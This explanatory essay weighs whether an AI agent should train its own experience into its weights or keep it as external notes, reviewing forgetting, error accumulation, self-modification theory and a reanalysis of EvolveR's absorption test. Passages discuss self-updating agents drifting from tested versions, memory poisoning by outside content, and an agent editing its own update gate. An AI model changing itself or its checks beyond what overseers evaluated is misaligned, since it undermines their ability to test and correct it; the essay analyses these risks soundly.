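# Should an AI agent absorb its own experience into its weights?

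## Experience, memory and weights in an AI agent

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model choose the next step of a task and then carries out that step. The model takes in the task and produces text, which can include commands to open a file, run tests or look up a customer. A surrounding program, the harness, executes each command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count planning, memory and tool use among the abilities that agents typically add to a bare language model.

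Every job leaves a record of what an agent tried and what happened. In continual learning, a system learns from such records while it is in use and must retain what it learned before. An agent can keep its lessons outside the model, as text it looks up while it works, or someone can train the model on them so that they become part of its weights. Researchers disagree about which is better, and about how much can go wrong when an agent does either without anyone checking.

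### Weights and context

A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. Weights are also called parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, explains that weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the network's output becomes useful. Together, the weights determine how the model behaves on any input.

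A model's input has to fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. An agent's window holds its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its commands. By the start of 2026, several companies' models could take in one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), but even a large window is temporary. Anthropic tells users in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that each session begins with a fresh context window.

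Suppose a company uses a coding agent on its billing software, where every function that handles money expects the amount in cents. The agent, whose training data contained plenty of code that counts in dollars, writes a $20 charge as 20 instead of 2000. An engineer explains the mistake and the agent corrects the line, but in a new session the next morning it writes 20 again.

### Why the weights stay fixed

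The correction entered the agent's context but did not change its weights. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen version and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) describes this sequence in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, using a fictional coding assistant much like the one above. A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it. Its developer may well collect feedback and train a successor, but that happens separately from use, and the successor goes through its own evaluation. Because the weights are frozen, testers can examine the same model that customers will use.

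The usual explanation for leaving an agent's weights alone is that updating them is expensive and difficult. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, list training infrastructure, the risk of forgetting, and a new round of evaluation and safety work for every update. They work for a company that develops external memory for agents, so they have an interest in promoting that alternative. But *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that rewrites its own library of skills, also attributes the prevalence of frozen models to the cost and complexity of repeated updates. The same paper raises the problem of too little data in a comic dialogue. A student proposes training the model on the 200 or so support tickets it got wrong, and the professor answers that it would overfit, which means it would fit those particular tickets and learn little that carries over to new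 ones.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on something new. Researchers first described it in small networks in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents improve over a series of linked assignments. If every user's feedback changed the weights, as Transformer points out, malicious users could easily train the model to behave badly, and even well-meaning users would probably gradually erode its original training.

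### Four things to do with a mistake

The company can do nothing with the correction. This is the default, and Tablan and colleagues think agents lose nearly all their learning opportunities this way. The engineer then has to type the same explanation again, which GitHub, the code-hosting company, gives as a reason for adding memory to its Copilot agents.

The company can instead keep the raw record: the files the agent opened, the wrong charge, the engineer's objection and the repair. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such a record a trajectory and defines it as a time-ordered sequence of observations and actions, ⟨(o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)⟩. Because the record leaves out almost nothing, one useful remark may sit among thousands of lines, and the agent may copy the bad code that is also there.

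A distilled principle is shorter. A model reviews the record and writes down a general lesson, which here might be "When calling a billing function in this repository, give the amount in cents." The system that Tablan and colleagues built stores its lessons in this when–then form. It saves them only after the job has ended and the outcome has been judged, so that a confident error made mid-task does not become a rule. Luo and colleagues distinguish a reflection on one attempt from a rule that a model draws from many similar ones. If the agent had also confused grams with kilograms and seconds with milliseconds, the broader rule might be to check which unit a function expects before calling it. That rule applies to more cases, but the agent would often still have to find the right unit itself.

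Records and principles are both external memory, which is text or data stored outside the model that the agent reads while working. Together they form the agent's experience pool. When the pool is too large to read in full, some part of the system has to select what is relevant to the current case. A relevance model is a second model that makes this selection before the agent uses a lesson or trains on it.

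The remaining option is to train the agent on its experience. If this succeeds, the agent writes 2000 with no note in its context. This is absorption (also called internalisation in papers), where the experience affects the agent's behaviour through its weights and the agent no longer looks it up.

A line of notation from *Continual Learning Exam* covers all four:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness keeps outside them, e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that turns the old state into the new one. If the company discards the experience, θ and s stay the same. Storing a record or principle changes only s, while absorbing the experience changes θ. A system can also change both.

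### What training on experience involves

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and computes a loss, a number that is large when the model thought the right token unlikely. The gradient of the loss records, for each weight separately, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. A gradient update then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

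θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the size of the step. Nowhere in this procedure does anyone enter "cents" at an address. The update shifts a great many numbers slightly, and the same numbers also take part in everything else the model does, which is why forgetting is such a persistent problem.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both use updates of this kind, but they reward different things. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the text that the model should have produced, such as the corrected billing code, and training makes that text more probable token by token. Because the model is rewarded for matching the example, it also learns any bad habits the example contains. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a scoring rule grades them, for instance by running the company's tests. Training then makes the choices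 in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Only the score affects training, so if the tests don't check the amount, a charge of 20 gets the same score as a charge of 2000. A third method, context distillation, trains a model to behave without the note as it does with the note in its prompt.

An agent's record contains a good deal that the model did not write: file contents, error messages, notes from the experience pool. Developers seldom want a model to learn to produce error messages, so they use a masked loss, which leaves chosen words out of the training signal:

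L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum runs over the tokens xₜ of the record, and mₜ is 1 for a token that counts toward the sum and 0 for one that does not. Masked tokens (mₜ = 0) still affect the model's predictions of what follows, but no update pushes the model to generate them. When the record includes a distilled principle, the model practises acting on the principle in its context, and it also learns to produce the principle if those tokens are not masked.

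Developers can train a model without changing its original weights by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and training only that. The popular type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables of weights to a large one. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, which has 16 million entries, two thin tables of width 8 have 64,000 in total. Transformer compares the result to a sticky note in a cookbook and observes that turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of sticky notes.

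### A stored note and a changed weight

Anyone at the company can read the sentence about cents. A legible update is one whose content a person can read in this way. If the agent makes a strange charge, an engineer can look up which notes were in its context. Hu and colleagues value text memory for high-stakes work because it allows this kind of tracing. A changed weight is one number among billions, so engineers can test what the model now does but can't read what it learned.

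Notes are also easier to edit than weights. If the company rewrites its billing code to count in dollars, someone changes one word of the note. GitHub automates part of this upkeep. According to its *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), the agent checks stored facts against the current code before applying them, and the facts expire after 28 days. To revise a lesson in the weights, developers have to train the model again, which costs money and again risks making it forget other things it has learned.

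The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees deletion as the sharpest contrast between stored text and weights. A harmful document can be deleted, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is mostly right, though adapters reduce the contrast because developers can detach one and recover the original model. They then lose everything the adapter held, because no one can remove a single lesson from it. Deleting text may not fully remove a lesson either. The memory system of Tablan and colleagues derives new lessons from clusters of old ones, so a bad lesson could persist in those derived from it after someone has erased the original.

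A lesson stored in the weights takes fewer resources per use than one stored in a note. A note takes up room in the context window each time the agent loads it, relevant or not, and an agent can follow only so many notes. Anthropic advises users to keep each instruction file for Claude Code under 200 lines, because longer files use more context and the model follows them less well. It also warns that the model treats these files as context, not as enforced settings, so the agent may read the sentence about cents and still write 20. Putting a lesson in the original weights takes a lot of computation during training, but using it afterwards takes no extra computation or context. The agent may still fail to apply the lesson, because training only shifts probabilities.

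Notes and weight changes also differ in how widely they apply. A note affects an agent only where the harness loads it, and GitHub restricts each of its stored facts about code to a single repository. Such limits depend on good bookkeeping. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a repair rule learned from one kind of programming task can turn up, through a shared memory, in the prompt for another kind. A change to the weights is present in every task, for every customer whose agent runs on those weights. This is desirable for a habit like checking units, but an agent that had absorbed the rule about cents too broadly would overcharge the next company's customers a hundredfold. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend weights for general patterns and ingrained skills, and text for facts that change often or that someone may need to verify.

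### Better, and under control

One question is whether absorbing experience into its weights makes an agent better at its work. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with frozen weights and a memory that persisted from task to task. The best completed 47.7% of the levels, which leaves room for improvement. But no system in the comparison trained on its experience, so the result cannot show that training would have helped, and some of the failures may be due more to hard tasks than to memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can learn through an evolving memory while the model stays unchanged. The most direct test of absorption, in the 2025 agent system EvolveR, found a slight loss of performance.

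The other question is whether people can oversee the agent as it changes. Answering the first question does not settle this one, because absorbing experience into its weights might improve the agent in a way that nobody can inspect, or might be harmless without improving the agent at all.

It matters whether the supplier or the agent runs the update. If the company's supplier gathers a month of corrections, trains a new version, tests it and then releases it, the weights change but the old sequence of train, freeze, evaluate and deploy stays intact. A self-updating agent changes its own weights or stored memory after deployment, based on its own experience. In the Oxford initiative's example, the assistant's weights shift whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, so the evaluation describes a model that no longer exists. Research systems already do something similar. *Scaling Self-Evolving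 Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) presents an agent that writes distilled experience into LoRA weights during a task.

Text can also change without a person checking it. In experiments by Tablan and colleagues, the agent wrote its own rules, which software then curated, with no human involved at any step. GitHub allows more supervision by letting repository owners review and delete what Copilot has stored (GitHub, 2026), but owners might not use this option.

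Drift is the gradual movement of a system's behaviour away from the version its developers tested. Researchers use the term misevolution for harmful changes produced by an agent's own self-improvement. One safeguard is to allow only bounded updates, which limit how far the system can move from the tested version. Whether an update is bounded is separate from whether it is legible. A developer could cap how far an adapter may move the model's behaviour and still be unable to read what the adapter contains. A one-line note telling the agent to skip the billing tests is easy to read but could change its behaviour a great deal.

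## Theoretical arguments for and against absorbing experience

The arguments for absorption are based on supposed limits of external memory, while those against it are based on how further training affects a network or on the concern that an agent's lessons may be wrong. Several of these arguments support a narrower conclusion than they first seem to.

### Limited space in the context

The simplest argument for absorption goes like this:

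1. An agent's useful experience keeps growing for as long as it works.
2. Its context window has a fixed size.
3. Experience can affect what the agent does only through the context or the weights.
4. So the agent must eventually absorb some of its experience or do without it.

Suppose the coding agent from the billing example adds 40,000 tokens to its record each day. The record would fill a one-million-token context window in 25 days and reach about 44 million tokens in three years. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a model in this position to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones and relies on diaries and whiteboards.

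The conclusion doesn't follow, though, because the agent never needs all of its experience at once. It can keep 44 million tokens in its pool and load the 2,000 relevant to the current job. The argument only works if a single job needs more lessons than fit in the window, or if the agent can't find the right ones. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) construct a job of the first kind. The agent has to follow a chain of m facts, none of which it can work out from the others, and the system loads at most K of them. If m is greater than K, the agent cannot be sure of the answer. They concede that a larger window, compression or repeated lookup would solve this.

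Context windows have also been growing 30-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, and models have become better at using them. If that continues even at a much slower pace, limited space will keep getting weaker as a reason to absorb experience. Absorbing a company's private lessons also requires giving its agent its own weights, so the supplier can no longer serve many customers efficiently from one shared copy.

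### The memo argument

Xu and colleagues' main argument for absorbing experience is that it helps an agent generalise. Lookup in external memory, which they call a memo, finds stored cases that resemble the present one, while training can extract a rule that also covers cases nobody stored. Similarly, a person who writes a lesson in a diary has it only when they consult the diary, whereas a person who has internalised it always has it.

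They make this precise with a theorem. Take a field with k basic concepts, where every job combines two of them, so that there are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent has stored the right answer for n pairs and always gets those right. The crucial premise is that on any other pair the frozen model is right at most a fraction ᾱ of the time, whatever examples it loads. Then

accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N)ᾱ

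and an agent that is to reach an accuracy of 1 − δ needs

n ≥ N(1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)

stored examples, a number that grows with the square of k. A suitable learner that changes its weights needs roughly d/δ examples, leaving out logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the class of rules it chooses from. For a simple rule, d can be far smaller than N.

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the frozen model gets half of the new pairs right and the target is 90%, the agent has to store 3,960 examples. If the model gets 85% right, the agent needs 1,650, and at 90% it needs none. The number of stored examples therefore depends heavily on ᾱ, the model's accuracy on new pairs. Xu and colleagues accept this and say ᾱ has to be measured. They expect it to be low where the rule was missing or rare in the training data, as with new clinical protocols or one company's legal conventions.

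The theorem's comparison somewhat favors the weights. It assumes a learner that finds the rule whenever the rule is in its class, but nobody has shown that fine-tuning a language model on an agent's records does this. It also assumes a ceiling on lookup. Xu and colleagues can derive that ceiling exactly in only one case, where the combinations follow no pattern. There the known answers carry no information about the rest, so training cannot predict the rest either. For rules that do have a pattern, their appendix corrects an earlier version of the proof by noting that a model may predict well without identifying the exact rule, because two different rules can agree almost everywhere.

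Distilled principles are a bigger difficulty for the memo argument. "Give the amount in cents" applies to every billing function in the repository, including the ones the agent has never opened. A learner that can find a rule from a few hundred examples can often do so offline and save the rule as a sentence or a short program for a frozen model to apply. Xu and colleagues grant that rules in the context can generalise this way. The memo argument is therefore weak against a pool of good principles, though it remains strong against a pool of raw records. It also remains strong for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an experienced reviewer's sense that a piece of code will be hard to maintain.

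Xu and colleagues are right that an agent with only external memory never changes its weights, so without its notes it is no more skilled than when it started. This may not matter to a company that always keeps the notes available. The experiments they cite have mixed results. In one, reflections worked better when stored in the weights than when stored externally, and the advantage was larger on unfamiliar types of question. In another, fine-tuning generalised about as well as putting examples in the context when both methods used the same model and data. They recommend using external memory by default, along with a separately controlled process for training experience into the weights.

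### Learning a whole new field

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, considers a more ambitious kind of learning. His examples are AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved over millions of games against itself, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. He imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks.

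Byrnes argues that people have to learn such a subject in order, since nobody understands eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, which allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Because the weights don't change between tokens, every pass starts without any understanding of the textbook's subject, and any notes the model has written are just more text that it doesn't understand. A human with the same books would succeed after some weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads. Byrnes concludes that real understanding of a new field has to be in the weights.

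A commenter named Alex disputed the claim that notes can't help. Alex argued that each token a model writes feeds the output of its last layers back into the first layer, so a chain of written reasoning can be much deeper than a single pass. Alex also suggested that reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen a matrix. Nobody had run the experiment at the time, and the disagreement is hard to settle without it.

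If Byrnes is right, an agent must change its weights to master new fields, but absorbing its own experience may not be enough. He does not expect a closed system of language models to invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. His argument therefore counts against relying on notes to master new fields, but gives only weak support for absorption.

Most jobs don't require an agent to invent linear algebra. The agent mainly has to learn facts, local conventions and rules built from concepts it already has, and notes may be enough for that. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches how a developer could train a model to keep good notes. The training would score the model on later tasks, both similar and dissimilar, so that it learns when a note applies, and would penalise long notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports no experiment and acknowledges some risk that the notes would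 become dense and hard to read. Alex argued that even automating AI research may not require learning as deep as linear algebra, because existing fields already supply the concepts.

Byrnes grants that language models are good at imitating someone who has studied introductory category theory for a month, but he thinks they fail more often in idiosyncratic private codebases, where many unfamiliar parts depend on each other. Maintaining such a codebase is an ordinary job, so some ordinary work may well require updating a model's weights. Even then, the agent would not have to update itself, since its supplier could retrain it.

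### Forgetting

A learning system has to be plastic enough to learn new things and stable enough to keep what it has already learned. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity dilemma, and neural networks have a severe form of it.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 9 + 1. Once it had learned them, they began teaching it the sums that include a two. After one round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets, suffered. Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in 1990 in networks that modelled human recognition memory, and adding more units did not fix it. In another of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, a network learned both of two lists when it studied them together.

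Because old and new tasks share weights, a training step on the new task also changes the loss on the old one, which to a first approximation becomes

L_old(θ − η∇L_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. If the sum is positive, practice on the new task also helps with the old one. If it is zero the old task is unaffected, and if it is negative the network starts to forget. (A network that has learned the old task perfectly has a gradient of zero there, so the damage begins only once its weights have moved.) Shared weights are also what lets a lesson carry over to cases nobody stored, which is the benefit that Xu and colleagues want from absorption. A lookup table has neither the benefit nor the problem.

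The argument against absorption is that an agent's new experience differs from its earlier training, and training on it changes shared weights, so old abilities will suffer. This argument was more convincing for the networks of 1989 than it is now. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers train large language models in stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger and pretrained networks forget less. In wide networks, the gradients of different tasks are closer to orthogonal, so the sum in the formula is closer to zero. Sometimes the old knowledge survives in the earlier layers, and retraining the output layers recovers it. The essay concludes that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced forgetting but have not eliminated it.

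That evidence comes largely from training in which developers choose the data, smooth the transitions between stages and test the result. An agent that learns on the job gets, for example, one company's support tickets in whatever order they arrive, and may have none of its original training data to mix in. A network that has trained for a long time may also lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes worse at learning anything new.

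External memory does not fully avoid interference either. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context. Introducing the second language made the model lose much of the first. Replacing some of its frozen layers with blocks whose weights update at different speeds reduced this forgetting, and the model kept nearly all of the first language.

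### Errors that produce more errors

An agent that writes its own lessons will get some of them wrong. If it trains on the wrong ones, its judgement gets worse, and it uses that judgement to write its next lessons. Errors can then accumulate without any further outside cause.

How far they accumulate depends on the numbers. The following model is the writer's own illustration, with invented figures. Let eₙ be the share of bad lessons in round n, b the share of fresh errors the agent makes in each round, and g the carry-over, meaning how many new bad lessons each existing one leads to in the next round. Then

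eₙ₊₁ = b + g·eₙ

If g is below 1, the share of bad lessons settles where e = b + g·e, which gives e = b/(1 − g). With b = 4%, it settles at 8% if g = 0.5 and at 40% if g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the share keeps growing until bad lessons predominate.

A short trial would not reveal the difference. Starting from no bad lessons, the two agents reach 6% and 7.6% after two rounds, but 8% and 26% after ten. Estimating g therefore requires repeating the absorption many times.

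If a filter removes half of the bad lessons in every round and good ones take their place, the worse agent settles at 0.02/(1 − 0.45), or about 3.6%, down from 40%. The drop is so large because the filter halves the carry-over as well as the fresh errors. But this assumes that every bad lesson is equally likely to be caught. If half of the fresh errors are of a kind the filter always catches, the other half are of a kind it never catches, and each kind leads only to more of itself, the second kind settles at 0.02/(1 − 0.9), or 20%. A filter that misses the same kinds of error as the agent is therefore much less useful than its average catch rate suggests.

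The model doesn't account for good lessons, which should reduce b over time, or for a filter throwing some of them away. It also leaves out differences in how much harm bad lessons do. Several bad lessons that agree with each other may be more persuasive than one, so g could rise along with e, though outside checks such as the company's tests would lower g. The model also omits changes in an agent's values as it reflects on its work, and deliberate attacks, which Xu and colleagues model separately. If each piece of outside content has a probability p of planting a lasting bad entry in memory, the chance of at least one after N pieces is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or 63% for p = 0.1% and N = 1,000.

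The equation also applies to an agent that keeps its lessons in notes, because reading its own bad notes can put it through the same cycle. The case against absorption therefore has to be that bad lessons are harder to find and remove in weights than in notes, so fewer get corrected between rounds.

### What mathematicians can prove about self-modification

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that rewrites itself can still learn from data. They describe a tension between utility and learning, because a change that improves an agent's score on the evidence it has now may make it less able to learn from later evidence.

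In their example, an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. Polynomials of degree d can produce every possible labelling of d + 1 points. If an agent can fit any labels, fitting the ones it saw is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly. The VC dimension of a family of predictors, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

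Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns the family of all predictors that the agent could reach by modifying itself. If that family has finite VC dimension, some number of examples is enough to get close to the family's best predictor with high probability, whatever distribution the data come from. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples guarantees this. The proof assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A working agent breaks that assumption because its actions influence what it sees next and because companies change their code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need further mathematics.

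The theorem is a weaker argument against absorption than it may appear. A network with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a finite number of digits, can compute only finitely many functions, so further training keeps it within a family of finite capacity. Wang and colleagues count retrieval memories among the changes that can enlarge the family, so the danger is greater for an ever-growing experience pool than for an adapter of fixed size. However, the guarantee for a model with billions of weights is too loose to be useful in practice, and a model without a guarantee may still learn well, since large networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts. The paper's result that an agent will modify itself out of learnability also needs the stronger assumption that the agent's utility directly rewards extra capacity.

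Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard, the Two-Gate rule. The agent may adopt a change only if the new version stays within a family of capped capacity and its error on separate validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. With high probability, measured error differs from true error by at most ε for every predictor in the family. Even if both measurements are off by ε in the unfavourable direction, the true improvement is still at least τ. Because each change must lower true error by at least τ, the number of changes is limited. If an agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best possible rate is 10% and τ is one percentage point, it can adopt at most 20 changes.

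The rule gives no protection if the agent can edit it. Whoever runs the system has to make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside the agent, or require changes to it to pass a further gate. That further gate would need protecting too, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same theory to safety. Corrections such as training from human feedback are learning signals, so they depend on the agent still being able to generalise from a limited number of examples. An agent whose capacity has grown without limit might satisfy every correction it receives without applying any of them to new cases. This follows from a worst-case theorem, so it does not show that any particular agent would behave that way. But an engineer who corrected such an agent's billing code could not rely on the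 theory to guarantee that the agent had learned more than that one case.

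## EvolveR's direct test of absorption

Theory doesn't settle whether an agent gains anything by training on its own lessons. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EvolveR* with a small language model that answers factual questions, and the model's scores fell slightly. The test is a side experiment in an appendix, and most of the paper is about an agent that keeps its lessons in an external pool and learns to use them. They later presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *From Interactions to Principles*.

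### How the agent learns

One question is who the Pinkerton detective agency's first female detective was. The agent reasons in writing, searches its experience pool for advice, searches Wikipedia for facts, and answers "Kate Warne". An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capitalization.

Wu and colleagues first fine-tune the model on about 700 example attempts that GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote to show it the format. They then alternate between two phases.

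In the offline phase, the weights stay frozen while the model rereads its own attempts and draws a guiding principle from each success and a cautionary principle from each failure. Each principle consists of a sentence of advice and a few short subject-predicate-object statements. For example, one guiding principle is to gather data on both items before answering a comparison question.

Many attempts lead to the same lesson, so the system merges duplicates. The model compares the new principles that came from the same question and keeps one for each distinct meaning. The system then uses a numerical measure to find principles in the pool with similar wording or content, and has the model check whether the old and new principles give the same advice. If they do, the system files the new attempt under the old principle. Otherwise, it adds the new principle to the pool.

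In the online phase, the agent takes 128 questions at a time and makes eight attempts at each. Each search of the pool returns the top three principles. The researchers then update the weights with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the reward for each attempt with the average across all eight attempts at that question. A correct answer earns 1 point, and good procedure earns up to 0.1 more. Part of that bonus is for searching both the pool and Wikipedia, so the agent gets a small reward for consulting its principles even when they don't help.

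The researchers mask the principles and Wikipedia passages that the agent retrieves, so the model reads them without training to produce them.

With 3 billion weights, EvolveR's agent averaged 0.382 over seven sets of test questions, where 1 means every answer was right. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the comparable system without a pool of lessons, scored 0.325. With 7 billion weights, EvolveR reached 0.417. Wu and colleagues compare this with a *Search-R1* score of 0.385 but leave out a better run at that size, for which Jin and colleagues report 0.431. The whole system's advantage is therefore clearer for the smaller model, which Wu and colleagues also used to test absorption.

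### Scoring the principles

Each principle p has a score that determines whether it stays in the pool:

s(p) = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A use is an attempt that drew on the principle, and a success is a use that ended in a correct answer. The system prunes any principle that scores below 0.3. It would remove a principle with 2 successes in 10 uses, which scores 3/12 = 0.25, but keep one with 3 successes, which scores 4/12, or about 0.33.

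A new principle starts with a score of 1/2. The added 1 and 2 soften the effect of early results only slightly. One failure lowers a new principle's score to 0.33, and a second lowers it to 0.25, which removes the principle from the pool. After many uses, the score is close to the plain success rate.

The score doesn't measure whether the principle caused the success. If a good principle raises the agent's success rate on a certain kind of hard question from one in ten to one in five, the system will still eventually prune that principle, but it will keep a platitude that comes up on easy questions.

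### Training on the principles

Wu and colleagues thought it sensible to keep the model from learning the text of documents it retrieved, but wondered whether it could benefit from absorbing its own principles. They therefore trained a variant of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with the retrieved principles unmasked and the Wikipedia passages still masked.

| Test set | Principles masked | Principles unmasked | Change |
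|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.434 | 0.433 | −0.001 |
| HotpotQA | 0.373 | 0.369 | −0.004 |
| TriviaQA | 0.584 | 0.583 | −0.001 |
| PopQA | 0.434 | 0.435 | +0.001 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.381 | 0.376 | −0.005 |
| MuSiQue | 0.137 | 0.124 | −0.013 |
| Bamboogle | 0.328 | 0.280 | −0.048 |
| Average | 0.382 | 0.371 | −0.011 |

EvolveR attributes this result to noise. The agent retrieves several principles at each step, and some of them don't fit the question. If it absorbs them all, it also trains on advice that is irrelevant or even harmful in that situation.

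The billing agent might retrieve three notes, about cents, time zones and file names. If it then writes the correct charge, the update makes all three notes more likely, although only the note about cents helped. Wu and colleagues suggest using an auxiliary model to weigh the relevance of each principle before absorption. In the masked loss, each note's tokens could then have a weight mₜ between 0 and 1, near 1 for the note about cents and near 0 for the other two.

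They offer this as a conjecture and didn't build the relevance model. They also didn't try simpler versions, such as absorbing only the top principle of the three or only principles with high scores. Later work has added checks to the process of training on experience. *ENGRAM* (2026), for example, selects the skills to train on and verifies the result before discarding the stored records.

### A difference of six questions

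The drop may not be real. The changes in the table add up to −0.071, and Bamboogle accounts for about two thirds of that (−0.048). Without Bamboogle, the average falls by only 0.004.

Bamboogle has only 125 questions, according to *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), each requiring the agent to find one fact in order to look up another. A score of 0.328 is 41 correct answers and 0.280 is 35, so two thirds of the evidence against absorption comes from a difference of six questions.

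Those six questions affect the average so much because it weights all seven test sets equally. *SkillForge* (2026) counts 51,713 questions across the same seven sets, so Bamboogle determines a seventh of the average with 0.24% of the questions. If Wu and colleagues used the full sets and every question counted equally, the drop would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

Chance could easily produce a difference of six. The two agents probably got partly different questions right. Suppose they disagreed on 16 questions, and the agent with masked principles was right on 11 and the other agent on 5. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin will give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

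The rest of the table gives slightly better evidence of harm, because five of the other six scores also fell. These drops aren't independent, though, because all the scores in a column come from one trained model. If that model's training happened to go a little worse, nearly all its scores would probably be a little lower.

Repeated training runs would show how much that kind of luck matters. Wu and colleagues report none, and give no error bars. Among later work on agents, *ReSkill* (2026) reports averages and spreads over three random seeds, and *R$^2$ Flow* (2026) over five runs. The standard deviations of *R$^2$ Flow*'s exact-match scores on HotpotQA and TriviaQA include 0.35, 0.70 and 0.86 percentage points. EvolveR lost 0.4 and 0.1 points on those two sets. The systems differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

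Other changes to the training moved the average at least as much as absorption did. When Wu and colleagues varied only the pruning threshold for a 1.5-billion-weight model, its average ranged from 0.265 to 0.276, a spread as wide as the absorption effect. Jin and colleagues raised the average of a 7-billion-weight model trained with GRPO from 0.350 to 0.410 by cutting the number of attempts per question from five to one. They also found that GRPO could collapse after many steps. A one-point difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of absorption.

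The experiment makes a large benefit from this method look unlikely. A small benefit, no effect and a small harm all remain plausible. Repeating both versions with several random seeds could narrow this down. The project's public repository, KnowledgeXLab's *EvolveR* (2025), provides the training code and a trained 3-billion-parameter model for doing so.

### Reciting a principle and acting on it

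Even if the drop is real, it may have a cause other than noise. Unmasking a principle trains the model to produce its words, but not necessarily to follow it. For example, a model could learn to write at the right moment that it should gather data on both items before answering a comparison question, and still look up only one. An agent that always looks up both has absorbed the lesson even if it can't state it.

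Learning to write a principle and learning to follow it are connected, because an agent that writes a good principle into its own context can then follow it. But the update on the principle's tokens trains the agent only to write it. The agent learns to follow the principle from the tokens of its later searches and answer, which both versions include in training.

GRPO is also a poor fit for training on retrieved words, because it is meant to adjust the model's own choices and those words come from the pool. *R-Search* (2025) gives this as a reason for masking retrieved documents, which would otherwise add noise to the gradient and pull training away from its objective. It still trains on the evidence that the model writes down after reading them. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) warns that a model trained on retrieved tokens learns to generate outside text instead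 of learning when and how to search.

Experiments with retrieved documents support the concern. When Jin and colleagues unmasked the retrieved passages, the average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343 for a model with 7 billion weights and from 0.303 to 0.262 for one with 3 billion. The drop was smaller in *ZeroSearch* (2025), from 36.07% to 34.53%, and the Bamboogle score didn't change. EvolveR's drop is smaller still. That may be because principles are short and the model wrote them, so learning to reproduce them disturbs it less than learning to reproduce pages of Wikipedia.

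A relevance model won't fix the problem if the model is learning to recite, because training would still teach it to repeat even a perfectly chosen principle. Researchers could separate the two explanations by unmasking only principles that a careful reader judged relevant. The scores should recover if noise from irrelevant principles caused the drop, and stay low if the cause was training the model to repeat principles at all.

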